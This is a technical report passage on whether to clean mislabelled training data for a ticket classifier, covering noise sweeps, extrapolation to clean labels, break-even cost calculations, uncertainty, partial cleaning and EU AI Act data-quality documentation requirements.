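Small runs have ranked datasets well when the larger model had no more than about 1 billion parameters, the benchmark separated the datasets clearly, and the learning rate was either very low or tuned to each dataset. The evidence is strongest for models that train on each text only once. Small runs have predicted which dataset is better more reliably than how much better it is, and a developer needs to know the size of the difference to decide how much to spend on cleaning.

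Loss has predicted accuracy best when models were trained on the same or closely related text, measured on the same test text, and compared before fine-tuning. The prediction is also more reliable for average accuracy across several tasks on which the models already do better than guessing. Clean and noisy training data may not count as closely related text, and none of these studies linking loss to accuracy tested this by varying a known noise rate.

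## Turning an audit into a training decision

Suppose a company has 3,818 labelled support tickets and wants to train a classifier that sorts tickets into twelve topics. Specialists check a random 1,000 of the labelled tickets and find 200 wrong labels, a noise rate of 20% with a 95% interval of 17.5% to 22.5%. The wrong labels are scattered across the topics with little pattern, so the noise is close to symmetric. The company corrects these labels and keeps the 1,000 checked tickets as a test set, which leaves 2,818 for training.

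The company can train on the 2,818 tickets as they are, have specialists check and correct all of them at $6 each (about $16,900 in total), or collect more tickets at $5 each that would contain the same share of errors as the current ones. The classifier will sort 150,000 tickets over its lifetime and each mistake costs $4, so one percentage point of accuracy is worth $6,000.

### Designing a noise sweep

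In a noise sweep, the company makes several copies of the training set, changes a known share of the labels in each copy, and trains the same model on every copy. The added errors should resemble the ones in the audit. For symmetric noise, the company can choose each wrong topic at random. If most mislabelled login tickets had the password label, the added errors should match the proportions the reviewers recorded. Errors that concentrate on oddly worded tickets are harder to imitate, because random selection mostly picks ordinary ones.

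The share of labels the company changes is not the final noise rate, because the dataset already contains errors. If the present rate is τ, there are c topics, and the company moves a random share p of the labels to another topic, the new rate is

τ + p·(1 − c·τ/(c − 1))

Starting from 20% with twelve topics, changing 10% of the labels gives a noise rate of 27.8%, and changing 20% gives 35.6%.

The corrupted sets should be nested, so that every label the company changes at the lower noise level also changes at the higher one. Khan and Misri did this by drawing one random number between 0 and 1 for each row and replacing the label if the number was below the chosen noise level. Without nesting, a difference in results between two noise levels could come from which tickets happened to get wrong labels.

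Each noise level needs several runs with different random seeds. Khan and Misri trained four models on all the clean rows, and their accuracy was almost the same, but pairs of them disagreed on an average of 9.5% of the test items. The model trained with 10% symmetric noise differed from a clean one on only 8.1%, so one run isn't enough to separate the effect of that much noise from the effect of changing the seed. The company would need 15 runs to test three noise levels with five seeds each.

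The test labels must stay clean. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) reports that, with 40% noise in both the training and validation labels, an image classifier scored 45.9% on the noisy validation labels and 69.9% on clean ones. Random errors in the test set also make differences between models look smaller. If 20% of the company's test labels were wrong at random, a true difference of 3.4 points would look like 2.7. If the test set contained the same consistent errors as the training set, cleaning the training set could appear to do harm, because a model that repeated the errors would score higher.

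This may partly explain why cleaning brought no gain in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026). The researchers removed or flipped suspicious labels in a dataset of 870,514 apps, and none of the resulting models did better than the one trained on the original labels. The test set came from the same collection process and contained the same kind of errors. The smallest intervention changed less than 1% of the labels, too few to make much difference in any case.

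Finally, the company has to decide whether to hold the total number of tickets or the number of clean tickets constant. Khan and Misri held the total constant, so more noise also meant fewer correct labels. With the company's 2,818 tickets, this design would leave about 2,250 correct labels at 20% noise and about 1,810 at 35.6%. It estimates the gain from correcting labels. To estimate the gain from deleting mislabeled tickets instead, the company would keep the same clean tickets and add mislabeled ones.

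Training on a larger dataset for the same number of passes also gives the model more parameter updates. Khan and Misri tested the effect of this by training on 564 rows for 20 passes instead of four, which matched the number of updates from the full set. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which closed 23% of the gap to the full set but was less than the difference between two ordinary seeds. Most of the benefit of a larger dataset therefore probably came from the extra rows.

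### Extrapolating back to clean labels

The sweep shows how accuracy changes above the present noise rate, but the company wants to know what would happen below it. Epidemiologists have the same problem when some of their patients' diagnoses are wrong. *A general method for dealing with misclassification in regression* (Kuechenhoff, Mwalili and Lesaffre, 2006) adapts SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation) to such errors. The researcher adds more errors of the known kind, fits a curve to the results, and extends the curve back to zero errors.

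If T is the table of error probabilities from the audit, adding the same noise a second time gives T². More generally, adding an amount λ of this noise in the sweep gives labels with error probabilities T^(1+λ). The current dataset has λ = 0, and clean data would have λ = −1.

Küchenhoff, Lederer and Lesaffre (2006), in *Asymptotic Variance Estimation for the Misclassification SIMEX*, tested the method on simulated data with a true regression coefficient of 1. When 20% of the yes-or-no outcomes were wrong, ignoring the errors gave an average estimate of 0.57. Extrapolating with a quadratic curve gave 0.90, and with an exponential curve 0.97. When 10% of one outcome and 30% of the other were wrong, the quadratic curve gave 0.85 and the exponential curve 0.89. The method removed most of the bias, but the estimate depended on the curve. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and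 Covariates* (2026) also warns that SIMEX works only if the researcher chooses the right curve.

Extrapolating along a straight line can overestimate the gain from cleaning. Khan and Misri's model scored 83.5% with 20% symmetric noise and 78.1% with 40%. A line through these two points reaches 88.9% at zero noise, but the models trained on clean labels scored 86.9%. Starting from 20% noise, extrapolating would have given a gain of 5.4 points when the real gain was 3.4, because the first few wrong labels did little harm.

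The extrapolation also assumes the added errors are the same kind as the existing ones and independent of them. The company can avoid these assumptions by correcting 700 randomly chosen tickets and training on them twice, once with the original labels and once with the corrected ones. This costs $4,200, and the corrections remain useful if the company later cleans the rest. The result will probably overstate the gain for the full dataset, because noise did more harm in Khan and Misri's runs when there were fewer rows. The comparison will also need many seeds, because accuracy varies more between runs on small datasets.

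### The break-even cost of cleaning

To compare cleaning with collecting, the company needs to know k, the number of clean tickets that one noisy ticket is worth. Matching n clean tickets takes n/k noisy ones, so the company would have to collect n·(1/k − 1) more. If checking and correcting a ticket costs c and a new ticket costs m, cleaning is cheaper when

c/m < 1/k − 1

Suppose the company's sweep gives the same results as Khan and Misri's, in which 2,818 rows with 20% symmetric noise were worth 39% as many clean rows. The table also shows a figure of 16% for 20% confusable-pair noise.

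| | Symmetric noise | Confusable-pair noise |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a noisy ticket, in clean tickets (k) | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Noisy tickets needed to match 2,818 clean ones | 7,200 | 17,500 |
| Extra tickets to collect | 4,400 | 14,600 |
| Cost of collecting them | $22,000 | $73,000 |
| Cost of cleaning the existing tickets | $16,900 | $16,900 |
| Break-even cost of cleaning, relative to a new ticket | 1.6 | 5.2 |

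Cleaning a ticket costs the company 1.2 times as much as collecting a new one, so cleaning is cheaper overall in both cases. With confusable-pair noise, it would still be cheaper even if it cost five times as much per ticket.

Each value of k comes from a single run, and the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for accuracy in the symmetric run was 81.1% to 85.6%. On Khan and Misri's clean results, this range corresponds to about 730 to 1,630 rows, so the break-even ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.9. The same calculation for confusable-pair noise gives 2.4 to 6.4. The company's ratio of 1.2 is inside the first range and well below the second, so the case for cleaning is clear only for confusable-pair errors.

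The calculation also assumes that k stays the same as the dataset grows. Khan and Misri found a k of 0.34 for symmetric noise with half of their rows and 0.39 with the full set. If k kept rising at that rate, about 6,200 noisy tickets would be enough, and collecting them would cost the same as cleaning. But if the errors mostly run in one direction between two topics, k will fall, and extra tickets may never be enough. None of the noisy runs used more than 2,818 rows, so the 7,200 figure is an extrapolation. Within the range they tested, Khan and Misri estimate that reaching 82% accuracy takes 859 clean rows or 2,149 rows with 20% symmetric noise, which is 2.5 times as many.

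A formula is a poor substitute for the sweep. The squared factor from the theory of lost data gives a k of 0.61 for twelve topics, which lowers the break-even ratio to 0.6 and would lead the company to collect more tickets. Simplified formulas can be even less accurate. For two labels, Subramanyam and colleagues approximate the effective share, (2Q − 1)², as Q². At Q = 0.8, this raises the effective share from 36% to 64% and lowers the break-even ratio from 1.8 to 0.6.

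For pretraining text, the same calculation usually favours collecting new documents over checking existing ones. In Subramanyam and colleagues' language-modelling fit, corrupted documents added almost nothing, so k is about equal to Q. With 20% of documents corrupted, the break-even ratio is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. Checking a document is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than a quarter of the cost of obtaining and training on a new one. This usually rules out checking by people, but an automatic filter can be cheap enough.

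### Combining the uncertainties

Cleaning may be cheaper than collecting and still not be worth the money. Here it costs $16,900. If it raises accuracy by 3.4 points, the company gains $20,400, a profit of $3,500. Khan and Misri measured a loss of 0.2 points when only 10% symmetric noise was present. Removing that much noise would bring in about $1,200 at the same cost, so in that case the company should train on the data as it is.

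The gain from cleaning is roughly the noise rate τ times the slope s, the accuracy lost per point of noise. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, their relative sizes combine as

(σ_G/G)² ≈ (σ_τ/τ)² + (σ_s/s)²

where G is the gain and each σ is a standard error. With 1,000 audited tickets, the noise rate has a standard error of 1.3 points, or 6% of its value. The number of answers that changed between Khan and Misri's clean and noisy models implies a standard error of about 0.9 points on the loss of 3.4, or 27%. Together these make 28%, so the gain from cleaning lies between 1.5 and 5.3 points with 95% confidence. The company breaks even at 2.8.

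The audit accounts for only about 5% of the combined variance, so checking more tickets would hardly reduce the uncertainty. An audit of 50 tickets would have contributed about as much uncertainty as the slope. The calculation should still include the audit's uncertainty. Küchenhoff and colleagues simulated wrongly recorded outcomes and estimated the error rates from 50 checked items per outcome. Ignoring the uncertainty in those rates made the standard errors 7% to 33% too small, depending on the data and the curve.

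If the company treats the profit from cleaning as normally distributed, with mean μ = $3,500 and standard deviation σ = $5,800, the chance of a loss is about 27%. Knowing the true gain in advance would be worth, on average,

σ·φ(μ/σ) − μ·(1 − Φ(μ/σ))

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ the probability of a value below the given one. This comes to about $1,000. Another pilot run can be worthwhile if it costs less than that, although a real pilot is worth less than perfect knowledge because it leaves some uncertainty.

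The best pilot here would repeat the training runs with more random seeds. Khan and Misri's model trained with 20% symmetric noise disagreed with a clean model on 10.9% of the test items, but two clean models already disagreed on 9.5%. Much of the uncertainty in the slope therefore comes from chance differences between runs, which the company can average out using only more computing time. With confusable-pair noise, the estimated gain of 7.4 points is worth $44,000, so another pilot would almost certainly not change the decision to clean.

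These figures do not account for error in the shape of the extrapolation curve. Before relying on a close result, the company should repeat the calculation with a second plausible curve. If the decision changes, correcting a small random subset of the data will be more informative than running extra seeds at the same noise levels.

A feasibility check can come even earlier. In *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) present Snoopy, a tool that estimates the lowest error any classifier could reach on a dataset, given its noise. If that error is above the company's target, a better model can't fix the problem. They also found that using these estimates while cleaning labels in stages saved considerable labelling time and money.

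### Cleaning part of the dataset

The company doesn't have to check every ticket. Suppose a detector ranks the tickets by suspicion, and the top 30% contain 70% of the errors. Checking those 845 tickets costs $5,100 and lowers the noise rate from 20% to 6%. Since the first 10% of symmetric noise did little harm in Khan and Misri's runs, this could bring most of the benefit of checking every ticket for less than a third of the cost.

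The company can test the detector on its 1,000 audited tickets, where it already knows which labels were wrong. This matters because detectors often miss consistent errors. For example, if the top 30% contained only 35% of the errors, checking them would still leave a noise rate of 13%, and the remaining errors could be the more harmful ones.

*Clean or Annotate* (2021) supports reserving part of a small labelling budget to relabel selected examples. In its experiments on several language tasks, this did as well as or better than the alternatives, including labelling some examples more than once. The best method was to double-check the examples that the model got wrong.

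Reviewers should correct suspicious tickets where they can, rather than delete everything the detector flags. In the Google Play study, one detector flagged 264,694 apps, almost a third of the dataset. Many were difficult but useful cases near the boundary between the two classes, and removing them hurt the model more than removing the noise helped it.

### What to record

The company should record enough for someone else to repeat the decision. The audit record should include how the company drew the sample, the instructions to reviewers, the noise rate with its interval, and a table comparing recorded labels with correct ones. The sweep record should include the kind and amount of added noise, the seeds, the result of every run, and whether the total amount of data or the amount of clean data stayed constant. The company should also record the costs, the curve it used to extrapolate, the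 decision, and the dataset versions before and after cleaning.

*Datasheets for Datasets*, a template that Gebru and colleagues published in 2021, has a place for most of this. A compliance guide by Standard Intelligence lists its seven sections as motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and cleaning, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The noise rate belongs under composition, and the corrections belong under preprocessing and cleaning.

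The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning. Part 2 (ISO, 2024) is the most relevant to an audit because it provides a model of data quality, measures for it and guidance on reporting them. Part 3 (ISO, 2024) sets requirements for managing data quality, and part 5 (ISO, 2025) is for the people who oversee an organisation's data. The European standards body CEN has adopted part 1 as *EN ISO/IEC 5259-1:2025* (2025), but adoption does not by itself create a presumption that a company complies with the EU's AI Act.

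Article 10 of the AI Act makes data quality a legal duty for high-risk systems. A ticket sorter would not normally be high-risk, but a similar classifier that filters job applications would. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and test data to suit the system's purpose and to reflect the people or situations it will deal with. The data must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible", a qualification that the page's non-binding summary leaves out. The article sets no maximum noise rate, so a developer has to justify the remaining errors in light of the system's purpose. A break-even calculation can support that justification, but it includes only the developer's costs, and an error that costs the developer little may be serious for an applicant.

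Article 10 also covers labelling and cleaning procedures, assumptions about what the data measures, and whether enough suitable data is available. The technical documentation listed on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page must include, where relevant, datasheets that describe where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned it. Developers must also document their test data and keep signed and dated test reports.

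These rules do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set these dates, partly because technical standards were late. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

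The amendment left Article 10's standard for errors unchanged. It moved the rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias into a new Article 4a, and it lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", submit simplified documentation. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant start date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Developers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.
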